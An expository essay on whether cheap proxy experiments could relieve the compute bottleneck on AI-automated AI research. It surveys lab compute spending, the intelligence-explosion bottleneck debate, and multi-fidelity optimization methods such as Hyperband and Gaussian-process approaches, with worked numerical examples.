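# Can Cheap, Small-Scale Experiments Remove the Compute Bottleneck on Automated AI Research?

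## The question and the argument behind it

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop AI: thinking of changes to a model, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results. AI companies already delegate much of this work. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes AI agents (models that do long tasks by themselves) that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects the agents also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

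The delegation seems to have made research faster. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Both numbers are uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%, arguing that a company has good reason to buy more computing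 power for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this growth in computing power is counted.

That dispute is about compute, the computation that goes into training and testing AI models. AI researchers are software, so a company can copy them, but it can't copy the chips they need for experiments. If most new ideas need a large, expensive experiment before anyone knows whether they work, then a company with a million AI researchers will have a long queue of ideas waiting to be tested. If small, cheap experiments are enough, the company can test those ideas much faster.

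### How researchers test an idea

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run sets their values. An algorithmic idea here means any change to the network's design or training that might produce a better model from the same compute. Examples include a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of data), a new architecture (the layout of the network), and a new data recipe (which texts to include, how strictly to filter them, and in what proportions to mix them). Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gives as examples the filtering of training data and the field's switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

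The basic test is simple. Researchers train two models that are alike in everything except the change, and compare them.

For pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, loss is a convenient measure for the comparison. The model reads a large body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven, since e⁻² ≈ 0.14. Researchers usually measure loss on text kept out of training, so that memorising does not help.

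The compute used by the test is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A standard approximation for Transformers is six FLOP per parameter per token of training text, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Reducing both the parameters and the tokens tenfold reduces the compute a hundredfold, which makes smaller experiments attractive. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The billion-parameter run would take less than a ten-thousandth of that. A proxy run is a small or short run that researchers use to predict the result of a large one. A full-scale run is one at or near the size at which the method will be used.

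Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. The score is the natural measure of success, but small models can be poor stand-ins for large ones here, because if a model is too weak to solve any of the problems, every attempt fails and there is nothing to reinforce. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, makes the related point that training models to reason at length or to follow human preferences would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 (2019), yet both probably matter a great deal at the size of GPT-4. Someone working with small models might well have had either idea, but would have needed a bigger model to see that it was useful.

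### Measuring an improvement in compute

A drop in loss from 2.52 to 2.50 is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers often convert it into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to achieve the same drop without the change that produced it.

Suppose the old training recipe reaches a loss of 2.5 after 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a new optimizer reaches the same loss after 10²⁰ FLOP. The optimizer's compute-equivalent gain is 3. A lab that adopts it can train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute as before to train a model that would have needed three times as much under the old recipe. Researchers call the product of the gain and the actual training compute "effective compute", which puts algorithmic improvements and additional hardware on the same scale.

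The factor of 3 in this example was measured at one level of loss. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the optimizer's gain might also be a factor of 3, or it might be a factor of 10, or nothing. An improvement is scale-dependent if its gain changes with the amount of training compute. A lab that has run only the small experiment cannot tell from that one result whether its improvement is scale-dependent.

### Where the compute goes

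Published estimates suggest that AI companies spend only a minority of their development compute on training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, along with $1.8 billion on running models for users. The final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost only around $500 million. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) then made the same kind of estimate for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

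| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share going to final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder includes experiments, which are research compute in the strict sense, but also the generation of synthetic training data and the training of models that were never released. These are shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

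The individual figures are rough as well. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. It also rests on a guess that the company was spreading its research costs over two years. A one-year schedule would put the share of final runs at about 12%, and a three-year schedule would put it at about 8%. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a single video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. But these uncertainties are far too small to reverse the pattern that all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final runs.

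No newer split between research and final training runs seems to be available, and Epoch AI still refers to its 2024 estimate. The proportions may have shifted since 2024, and spending has grown. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense nearly quadrupled in a year, to $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

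In the OpenAI figures, the $4.5 billion that did not go to final runs was nine times what that year's final runs cost. It would have paid for 900 experiments at a hundredth of the final runs' combined cost, or 90,000 at a ten-thousandth. A lab that can learn what it needs from the smaller experiments can therefore test a hundred times as many ideas on the same budget as a lab that needs the larger ones.

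### The bottleneck objection

People who expect AI to speed up its own development often imagine a software-only intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, with no additional hardware. The main objection is that compute would hold it back. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, sets out this objection clearly and then argues against it. According to the objection, machine learning is empirical. Researchers can't work out from first principles which ideas will succeed, so they have to run experiments, which take compute. Clever researchers can make better use of the compute they have, but only up to a point. Beyond that, adding more researchers doesn't help because there is no spare compute to run their experiments.

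The sceptic in Davidson's dialogue argues that once experiments are as efficient as they can be, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down again, rather than continue at the new, faster pace as an optimist might expect. Ideas get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first, so each further advance takes more experiments than the last.

Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares AI research to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time. Automated AI research has an additional complication, because the researchers themselves run on chips. Unless an AI company buys more hardware or reduces the compute its models need, each additional automated researcher leaves less compute for experiments.

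In practice, hardware is growing quickly, but the objection only requires it to grow much more slowly than the supply of research labour. Economists use a production formula to describe how badly a shortage of one input limits output. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate this effect from the records of four AI labs.

### The case for cheap experiments

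The opposing argument is that the sceptic has counted the wrong thing. What researchers need is knowledge about which ideas work, and compute is only the usual way of buying it. If the price falls far enough, a fixed stock of chips stops being much of a constraint. Davidson gives several versions of this reply, among them smaller experiments, better-designed ones, and stopping early when a run is going badly. Spelled out so that it supports a self-sustaining acceleration, the argument needs five premises:

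1. Cheap tests give enough information per unit of compute.
2. Their results hold at full scale.
3. AI agents can supply good ideas and read the tests correctly.
4. The work that still needs full-scale runs is small, or shrinks.
5. The resulting speed-up feeds back strongly enough to sustain itself.

The first two are easy to confuse, but they fail for different reasons. Two training runs of the same recipe with different random starting points end at slightly different losses, so a single small run may not show whether an idea is slightly better or just lucky. Researchers can solve this noise problem by paying for repeat runs and averaging the results. But if an idea helps small models and does nothing for large ones, repeating the small run will only make researchers more confident of the wrong answer. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good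 at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", which Epoch AI cites in support of the bottleneck objection. Fidelity is the technical word for how closely a cheap experiment reproduces the expensive one. Much depends on whether the errors from low fidelity are random or consistent.

The third premise is about the researchers. Small-scale experiments are most useful for screening, which means testing many ideas to choose the few that get a larger test. Screening a thousand ideas is pointless if they are all bad. It can also go wrong when some are good, because the top result out of a thousand noisy ones is probably partly due to luck, and an agent that doesn't account for this may send the wrong candidate forward. AISI reports that people still do the judging at AI companies, so the record of agents working with little supervision is important evidence.

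The fourth premise concerns the large-scale confirmation that even excellent screening leaves to be done. Forethought has published an argument that this is less of an obstacle than it looks. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability on the same chips. The sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, which each use perhaps 1% of the lab's compute, and that better algorithms do not make room for more of these. Davidson answers that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good reason to doubt that progress needs a constant supply of such experiments. It is a weaker reason to think that progress could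 speed up tenfold with no increase in them, because researchers' compute for experiments of every other size grew rapidly over the same decade.

The fifth premise differs from the others because someone can reject it and still expect small-scale experiments to transform AI research. Faster research produces better AI researchers, who speed up research further. This loop speeds up if each round of improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and dies away if not. An earlier Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Davidson also lists the months it can take to train each new generation of AI as an obstacle, separate from the limited number of experiments.

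### Easing the bottleneck and removing it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating these as the same thing. Suppose that an advance currently costs 100 units of research compute. Of these, 80 go on experiments that a proxy run could replace at a hundredth of the cost, and 20 on runs that have to be large. After the switch the advance costs 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 units, and the lab makes about 4.8 times as many advances on the same chips. In general, if a share *f* of the compute goes on work that must stay at full scale and the rest becomes *k* times cheaper, the speed-up is

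1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

which can never exceed 1/*f*, however large *k* becomes. (Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It assumes here that compute is the only thing holding the lab back.) In the example the limit is 5. Making the proxy runs a million times cheaper, or free, gains almost nothing beyond the 4.8.

Such a lab has greatly eased its bottleneck, and doing five years of research in one year would be a startling change. But it faces a new limit, and adding more AI researchers will not raise that limit unless they find a way to reduce the remaining 20 units. To remove the bottleneck, they would have to keep reducing them until *f* was so small that compute no longer determined the pace of research.

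## Methods for combining cheap and expensive experiments

Engineers and statisticians have long faced a similar bottleneck, because the test they trust is too expensive to run often and the cheaper test gives distorted results. Multi-fidelity optimization combines the two tests. It aims to find the candidate that does best on the expensive test while running that test as rarely as possible.

Machine learning researchers can make an experiment cheaper by training a smaller model, using less data, or stopping training after fewer steps. In chemistry and engineering, researchers can run a coarser simulation. Researchers can also skip the experiment and estimate its result with a learned predictor, which is a model trained on the results of earlier experiments.

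*Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation* (Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of saving compute by using less data. A statistician estimating the shape of a distribution from 3,000 data points has to choose how much to smooth the estimate. Testing each amount of smoothing on only 300 points takes much less compute. The best setting for 300 points is not the best for 3,000, but settings that do terribly on 300 points also do terribly on 3,000. The statistician can therefore use the small tests to rule out those settings and run the full tests only on the rest.

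### Correcting the cheap test

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, proposed a statistical way to combine cheap and expensive runs, and demonstrated it on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In its simplest form the model is

full(x) = a · cheap(x) + δ(x)

Here x is whatever the researcher can vary, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters. The terms cheap(x) and full(x) are the results of the two tests at that setting. The constant a rescales cheap(x), and δ(x) is the difference that remains after rescaling.

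Suppose a small model reaches losses of 3.20, 3.10 and 3.15 at three learning rates, a is 0.8, and δ is 0.02 throughout. The large model's losses, which are a times the small model's plus δ, are then 2.58, 2.50 and 2.54. The learning rates rank in the same order for both models, and two full-scale runs are enough to work out a and δ.

More realistically, δ changes with x. For example, large models might do slightly worse at high learning rates than you would predict from small ones. If δ changes gradually, researchers can estimate it from a handful of full-scale runs spread over the range, and use small-scale runs to fill in the detail between them. If δ changes abruptly from one learning rate to the next, each full-scale run corrects the small-scale result only at its own learning rate, and researchers need about as many full-scale runs as they would have needed without the small-scale ones.

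Researchers usually represent both parts with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that assume similar settings give similar results. For every untested setting, a Gaussian process provides a prediction and a margin of uncertainty. *On Some Tunable Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual construction, which fits one Gaussian process to the many cheap results and another to the differences between cheap and expensive results.

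A cheap test can be badly wrong and still fit this model well. If a is negative, whatever helps the small model hurts the large one, but the cheap results are just as informative once researchers know to reverse them. The cheap results become worthless when a is close to zero.

The model works less well for unrelated ideas. For δ to be smooth, some candidates have to be near one another. Two learning rates can be, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a new optimizer to be near a new data filter, so measuring δ for one reveals little about δ for the other. For a list of unrelated ideas, a lab can at best learn how closely small-scale and full-scale results agree on average, and use that to decide how far to trust the next small-scale result.

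### Dropping candidates early

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes successive halving, which uses no statistical model. Researchers give every candidate the same small amount of training, discard the worse half, give the survivors more training, and repeat until one candidate remains. They can also keep a third each time instead of half.

Suppose there are 81 candidates, and a full training run takes 81 units of compute while the shortest run takes one. A unit might be one epoch, a single pass over the training data.

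| Round | Candidates | Units of training each | Cost from scratch | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | 54 |
| Total | | | 405 | 297 |

Training all 81 candidates in full would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about sixteen times the 405 units of the five rounds. The last column assumes that survivors resume from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), which reduces the five-round total to 297 units.

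The saving grows with the number of candidates. With 6,561 candidates and a shortest run of 1/6,561 of the full length, nine rounds use 59,049 units instead of 43 million, a saving of more than 700-fold. However, such a short run may contain no information about the final result.

The best candidate survives only if it ranks in the top third at every cut. In the first round, it has to beat 54 of its 80 rivals after a single unit of training. Li and colleagues show that the better of two candidates is certain to be ahead if each loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final losses. If the candidates will end at 2.50 and 2.54, each has to be within 0.02 of its final loss. If the rival will end at 2.80, within 0.15 is close enough. A short run can therefore rule out a bad candidate, while close rivals need long runs. Successive halving divides its budget accordingly.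 The condition is stricter than necessary, since two losses can be in the right order even when both are far from their final values.

*Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), a review of methods for tuning the settings that researchers fix before training, states a looser version of the assumption, that performance should change fairly smoothly as the budget per candidate grows.

The main danger is that some settings, such as a low learning rate, can look poor early in training but perform best in the end. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (Egelé, Guyon and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem by its established name, "short-horizon bias". The error comes from the low fidelity of short training runs, not from noise.

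Nobody knows in advance how short the first runs can safely be. Li and colleagues' Hyperband algorithm therefore runs successive halving several times, varying the number of candidates and the length of the first runs. In their example, training one candidate in full takes 81 units. The most aggressive schedule starts 81 candidates on 1 unit each. Other schedules start 27 candidates on 3 units each, 9 on 9 units and 6 on 27 units, and the most cautious trains 5 candidates in full. Together the schedules try 128 candidates using 1,701 units, compared with 10,368 units for training them all in full.

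When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the schedule that started with 27 candidates did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well without anyone having to choose a schedule in advance. On three other image-recognition datasets, Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as training randomly chosen candidates in full. On two of these datasets, though, repeating the most aggressive schedule worked better than Hyperband, which divides its compute among several schedules.

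Hyperband's hedge limits the damage when short runs mislead. According to *DEHB* (2021), Hyperband is provably at most a constant factor slower than random search. On long searches, however, it can fall behind methods that use earlier results to choose what to try next, because it keeps drawing candidates at random.

### Choosing each test by its information and cost

Bayesian optimization is the best-known family of methods that use earlier results to choose the next test. A surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts the result at every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition rule then scores each possible next test, favouring settings with good predicted results or very uncertain predictions. After each test, the algorithm updates the surrogate and applies the rule again.

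When tests are available at several fidelities, the rule for choosing the next test has to pick both a setting and a fidelity. One of the rules used in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the expected improvement at a setting by the correlation between the proposed test and the full one, then divides by the cost of the proposed test.

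Suppose the expected improvement is 0.02, the full test costs 1, and a cheap test costs 0.1 and has a correlation of 0.6 with the full one. The cheap test scores 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 0.12 and the full test scores 0.02, so the algorithm runs the cheap one. As cheap results accumulate around that setting, most of the remaining uncertainty is about δ, which further cheap tests can't reveal. The correlation therefore falls, and once it drops below 0.1, the full test scores higher.

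Other rules estimate how much each test would reveal, per unit of compute, about the best achievable result. All of these rules depend on the surrogate's estimate of how small-scale and full-scale tests are related, and that estimate can be wrong.

#### What a guarantee requires

Kandasamy and colleagues avoid estimating the relationship by assuming a limit on how bad the cheap test can be. Their algorithm, MF-GP-UCB, takes as given that the cheap and full scores never differ by more than a known amount, ζ, at any setting. (Higher scores are better here.)

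For each setting, the algorithm calculates an optimistic estimate of the full score from the full tests by adding a margin for uncertainty to the predicted score. It calculates a second estimate the same way from the small-scale tests, then adds ζ because the full score could be that much higher than the small-scale score. Both estimates are upper limits, so it keeps the lower one. It then selects the setting where this limit is highest. If the small-scale score there is still uncertain, it runs the small-scale test. Otherwise, it runs the full test.

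Suppose that a setting's small-scale score differs from its full score by at most ζ = 0.05, and that the highest full score is 0.90. Any setting with a small-scale score below 0.85 cannot be the best, so the algorithm can rule it out without a full test. The remaining settings all have full scores of at least 0.80. Small-scale tests can't narrow them down further, because even an exact small-scale score leaves the full score uncertain by 0.05 in either direction.

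Kandasamy and colleagues prove a bound on the algorithm's regret, the difference between the best possible score and the best score it has found with a full test. For common versions of the problem, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of full tests the budget allows. A search that uses only full tests has the same rate, but cheap tests narrow the region that the full tests have to explore, and the bound is roughly proportional to the square root of that region's size. If cheap tests rule out 99% of the possible settings, the bound is about a tenth as large, as if the lab had run a hundred times as many full tests.

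That is a large gain, though the remaining 1% still needs full tests. A better proxy, with a smaller ζ, would shrink the region further, but more tests with the same proxy would not.

The guarantee also applies only after the algorithm has spent a minimum amount, because it starts by exploring with cheap tests. "Never worse" than full tests alone holds only up to a constant factor. A more serious limitation is that ζ is usually unknown. In their experiments, Kandasamy and colleagues started with a low guess and raised it whenever a pair of results contradicted it.

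They also tried the more obvious strategy of searching extensively with the cheap test, then running full tests on the settings that scored highest. This strategy often made almost no further progress once the full tests began, because all of its candidates were close to the cheap test's optimum and the true optimum was elsewhere. An AI lab runs the same risk if it runs large experiments only on the ideas that did best in small ones.

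#### Pausing and resuming training runs

The loss curve from a partly finished training run may help predict the run's final loss. Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimization, which Swersky and colleagues proposed in 2014, trains several candidates for a while, pauses ("freezes") them, and predicts the final loss of each from its curve so far. It then either resumes ("thaws") a promising run or starts a new one. Unlike successive halving, it can return to a candidate it set aside earlier.

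These predictions rely on assumptions about the shape of the curve, for example that loss falls quickly at first and then levels off. Li and colleagues object that such assumptions are often hard to verify, and that methods which depend on them can do much worse when the assumptions are wrong.

### When cheap tests make the search worse

*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a cheap source of information can make a search worse, because existing algorithms don't ignore a useless source quickly enough. The experiment used a standard six-dimensional test function and a cheap source that cost a fifth as much as the real one. When the cheap source was a biased version of the real function, the multi-fidelity search improved faster than a search with full tests alone, but when it was an unrelated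 function, the multi-fidelity search never got as close to the optimum as the search with full tests.

Mikkola and colleagues suspect that the algorithm used up its budget determining that the two functions were unrelated. Making each test of the useless source use more of the budget didn't stop this. When such a test used 80% as much as a full test, one algorithm still put 82% of its budget into that source.

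The rMFBO safeguard runs a conservative search and a multi-fidelity search side by side. The conservative search proposes the test it would run if only full tests were available, and the algorithm runs that test by default. It follows the multi-fidelity proposal instead only if the surrogate can already predict the conservative test's result fairly precisely and the multi-fidelity proposal offers enough information for the resources it uses. Whenever the algorithm skips a conservative test, it gives the conservative search the predicted result, which keeps that search close to the path it would have taken with real results.

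Mikkola and colleagues prove a "no harm" theorem for this method. With high probability, and with one extra full test in the budget, the safeguarded search is at most a small margin worse than full tests alone. But this margin grows exponentially with the number of tests, so, as they acknowledge, the theorem is useful only in the early rounds.

The safeguard mostly worked in their experiments, but it lost some of the benefit of a good proxy. In one experiment, they tuned a program that predicts the progression of diabetes by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, using 10 trees as a faster stand-in for 100. The 10-tree version was an excellent proxy. One safeguarded algorithm kept most of the benefit, while another fell behind the same algorithm without the safeguard in the second half of the search.

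#### How good the cheap test has to be

Sabanza-Gil and colleagues measured when multi-fidelity search costs less than using full tests alone. They varied the cheap test's cost and its R², the share of the variation in full results that a straight-line prediction from the cheap results explains. On two artificial test functions, multi-fidelity search cost up to 53% and 33% less when the cheap test cost a tenth as much as the full test and had an R² above 0.9. It cost 7% and 11% more when the cheap test cost half as much as the full test and had an R² below 0.75.

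They then studied three chemistry problems. The savings in the table are for the better of two acquisition rules, except in the last row.

| Task | Candidates | Cost of cheap test (full test = 1) | R² | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials that separate two gases | 608 | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Solvation energy of molecules | 641 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Polarizability of molecules | 1,134 | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
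| Polarizability, with a deliberately worse cheap test | 1,134 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% with one rule; the other missed the target |

Even when these methods succeed, they save much less compute than the gap between the coarse and accurate tests would suggest. For the porous materials, the coarse simulation was about fifteen times faster than the accurate one (15 minutes versus 230), but using it reduced the search's total compute time by only a factor of about three. The algorithm ran roughly four coarse simulations for each accurate one, so the accurate simulations still took up about 80% of the compute time. Proxy runs in AI can use a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute of a full run, which makes the share spent on full runs matter even more.

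These savings are also measured at 90% of the improvement that the search with full tests achieved. When Sabanza-Gil and colleagues required their multi-fidelity search to match the best result on the two artificial functions, it needed a larger budget than using full tests alone. Cheap tests helped the search get close to the optimum, but did not help it close the remaining gap.

As a rule of thumb, they recommend a cheap test that costs less than a tenth of the full one and has an R² above 0.8. This is a demanding standard, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.9 for a straight-line fit. They stress that meeting it guarantees nothing and that R² is hard to estimate before the search begins. A lab that can afford only a few full-scale runs will find it especially hard to tell whether its proxy is good enough.

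In newer studies, the benefit of cheap evaluations depends on their cost and quality in much the same way. The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) concludes that cheap evaluations help when they provide enough information about the real target to justify their cost. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tests a new algorithm with the cost of a full evaluation set at 50, and reports that performance worsened as the cost of a cheap evaluation rose from 1 to 25.

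The acquisition rule also matters. *Inverse Design of Cellular Composites for Targeted Nonlinear Mechanical Response* (2026) compares three multi-fidelity rules with a search that uses only full tests. On one standard function, two of the rules improved at about the same pace as that search, and the third did far better. A poor result with one rule is therefore weak evidence that the low-fidelity test is useless.

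### Whether the elaborate methods are worth it

Egelé and colleagues compared successive halving, Hyperband and learning-curve prediction with a deliberately crude method that trains each of 200 candidates for one epoch, trains the best three for 100 epochs and picks the winner. This takes 200 + 300 = 500 epochs, while training every candidate in full takes 20,000. On the main test problem, the crude method and successive halving both ended with about the same error as full training, but successive halving used four times as many epochs as the crude method. The results were similar across four collections of benchmarks.

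In a follow-up on 17 datasets, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) varied the crude method's fixed stopping point from 1 to 100 epochs. On 16 of the datasets, the crude method offered a better range of trade-offs between training time and accuracy than any of the more elaborate methods. One problem with the curve predictors was overconfidence. They used almost the same amount of training whether they were set to drop a candidate at 50% certainty that it would lose or only at 95%.

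This means a lab may not need clever algorithms to benefit from cheap screening. But the screening in this test was easy, because the candidates were random combinations of settings for small networks and many of them were simply broken. On three of the datasets, about 80% did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. A single epoch is enough to weed those out. An AI lab improving an already good recipe is usually comparing candidates that perform similarly, which are much harder to tell apart early in training.

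Learning curves are also less orderly than many methods assume. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected curves showing how the error of various learning algorithms changes with the amount of training data on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, either because error rose with more data or because the gains didn't diminish. The proportion was 1.5% for decision trees and 28% for a simple kind of neural network. The paper also found that successive halving is less reliable when curves cross. The datasets are tables rather than text, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

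One remedy is to rank candidates by their predicted final result instead of their current one. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that predict clicks, in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*. The method was competitive, but the extra compute was better used on ordinary successive halving, because the predictor had to be trained on complete runs. A lab with a large archive of old runs could avoid much of that extra compute. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) describes a version that starts with a prior estimate of each candidate's quality and updates it as the candidate's learning curve comes in.

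Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so a one-epoch screen would take nearly as long as the whole run. A small-scale test has to train for a fraction of an epoch or use a smaller model, and the standard methods don't easily combine these two ways of saving compute. *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025), which studies how to choose the proportions of different texts in the training data, uses a version of Hyperband for comparison. That version had no straightforward way to vary model size as well as training length, so all its tests used models of the target size and missed the extra compute savings from smaller ones.

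## What an imperfect cheap test is worth

A simple model can quantify how much a lab gains from an imperfect cheap test. In it, a lab runs one cheap test on each of N ideas and adopts the idea with the best result. The model estimates how good that idea will be at full scale.

Each idea has a true gain, which is the improvement it would bring in a full-scale run. Assume for now that true gains follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. The cheap results follow one too, and their correlation with the true gains is c, the screening correlation. A perfect test has a c of 1 and a useless one has a c of 0. The winner's average gain then follows in three steps:

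1. Write x for an idea's cheap result, counted in standard deviations above the average cheap result.
2. Ideas with cheap result x have an average true gain of c·s·x, measured from the average idea. Individual ideas scatter around this value with standard deviation s√(1−c²), and the scatter has nothing to do with x.
3. The winner has the largest x of the N ideas. Call the average size of this largest value m(N). The scatter averages out to zero, so the winner's average true gain is **c · s · m(N)**.

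*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates m(N) up to N = 200, giving 1.54 for 10 ideas and 2.51 for 100. For larger N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula m(N) ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which yields 3.24 for 1,000 ideas.

With 1,000 cheap tests at c = 0.5, the winner's average gain is 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 s. Perfect tests of about 12 ideas would do equally well, since m(12) = 1.63. At c = 0.9, the winner's average gain is 2.92 s, and matching it would take about 340 perfect tests. If a perfect test takes a full run and a cheap test uses a thousandth of that compute, all 1,000 cheap tests together use as much compute as one perfect test. That is about a twelfth of the compute that equally good perfect tests would use at c = 0.5, and about a 340th at c = 0.9.

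These savings don't hold at every budget, because m(N) grows very slowly. The table compares spending the whole budget on full tests with spending it all on small-scale tests, each of which uses a thousandth of the compute of a full test. Gains are in units of s.

| Budget (full runs) | Full tests only | Cheap tests only, c = 0.5 | Cheap tests only, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
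| 10 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 3.47 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.19 | 3.95 |

At c = 0.5, a lab that can do more than about 30 full runs would do better using only those than using only cheap tests. For large N, N cheap tests are worth roughly N^(c²) perfect ones, so at c = 0.5, matching twice as many perfect tests takes 16 times as many cheap ones. The bottom row also holds only if the lab has 100,000 ideas to screen and they are as good on average as its first hundred.

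The formula measures gains relative to the average idea, which may well make the model worse. If the average idea makes it worse by 2 s, the idea that scores best in 1,000 cheap tests is on average 0.4 s worse than no change when c = 0.5, and 0.9 s better when c = 0.9.

### Better tests or more of them

Raising c from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the winner of 1,000 tests from 1.62 s to 1.94 s. Testing ten times as many ideas at c = 0.5 improves it to 1.93 s. At least in this range, raising the correlation by 0.1 therefore helps about as much as testing ten times as many ideas. At c = 0.9, testing ten times as many ideas helps more than making the test perfect.

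Scannell and Bosley (2016) reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They modelled how often a candidate that passes a screen turns out to be a good drug. Over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between screening results and drug quality mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened. When the correlation was very low, screening even several orders of magnitude more candidates barely helped.

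In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists became perhaps 800 times as productive at making drug-like molecules, and automated screening later cut the cost of testing them tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. To explain this, Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry had used up the diseases for which it had good laboratory tests, and was running more and more tests that were less predictive. This is a hypothesis. AI labs also have an advantage, because they can repeat an experiment on a slightly larger model and drug companies can't do the equivalent with patients. But drug research is still a precedent for a huge increase in cheap testing that didn't make the final product cheaper to find.

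If the problem is noise, a lab can raise c by repeating its tests. Suppose cheap results would have a correlation of 0.8 with true gains without noise, and half the variance of a single result is noise. Then c is 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.566, and averaging four runs of each idea raises it to 0.716. With 1,000 cheap runs, the lab does better by testing 250 ideas four times each, which gives 0.716 × 2.82 = 2.02 s, than by testing 1,000 ideas once, which gives 0.566 × 3.24 = 1.83 s. But repetition can't raise c above 0.8, the limit set by the tests' low fidelity.

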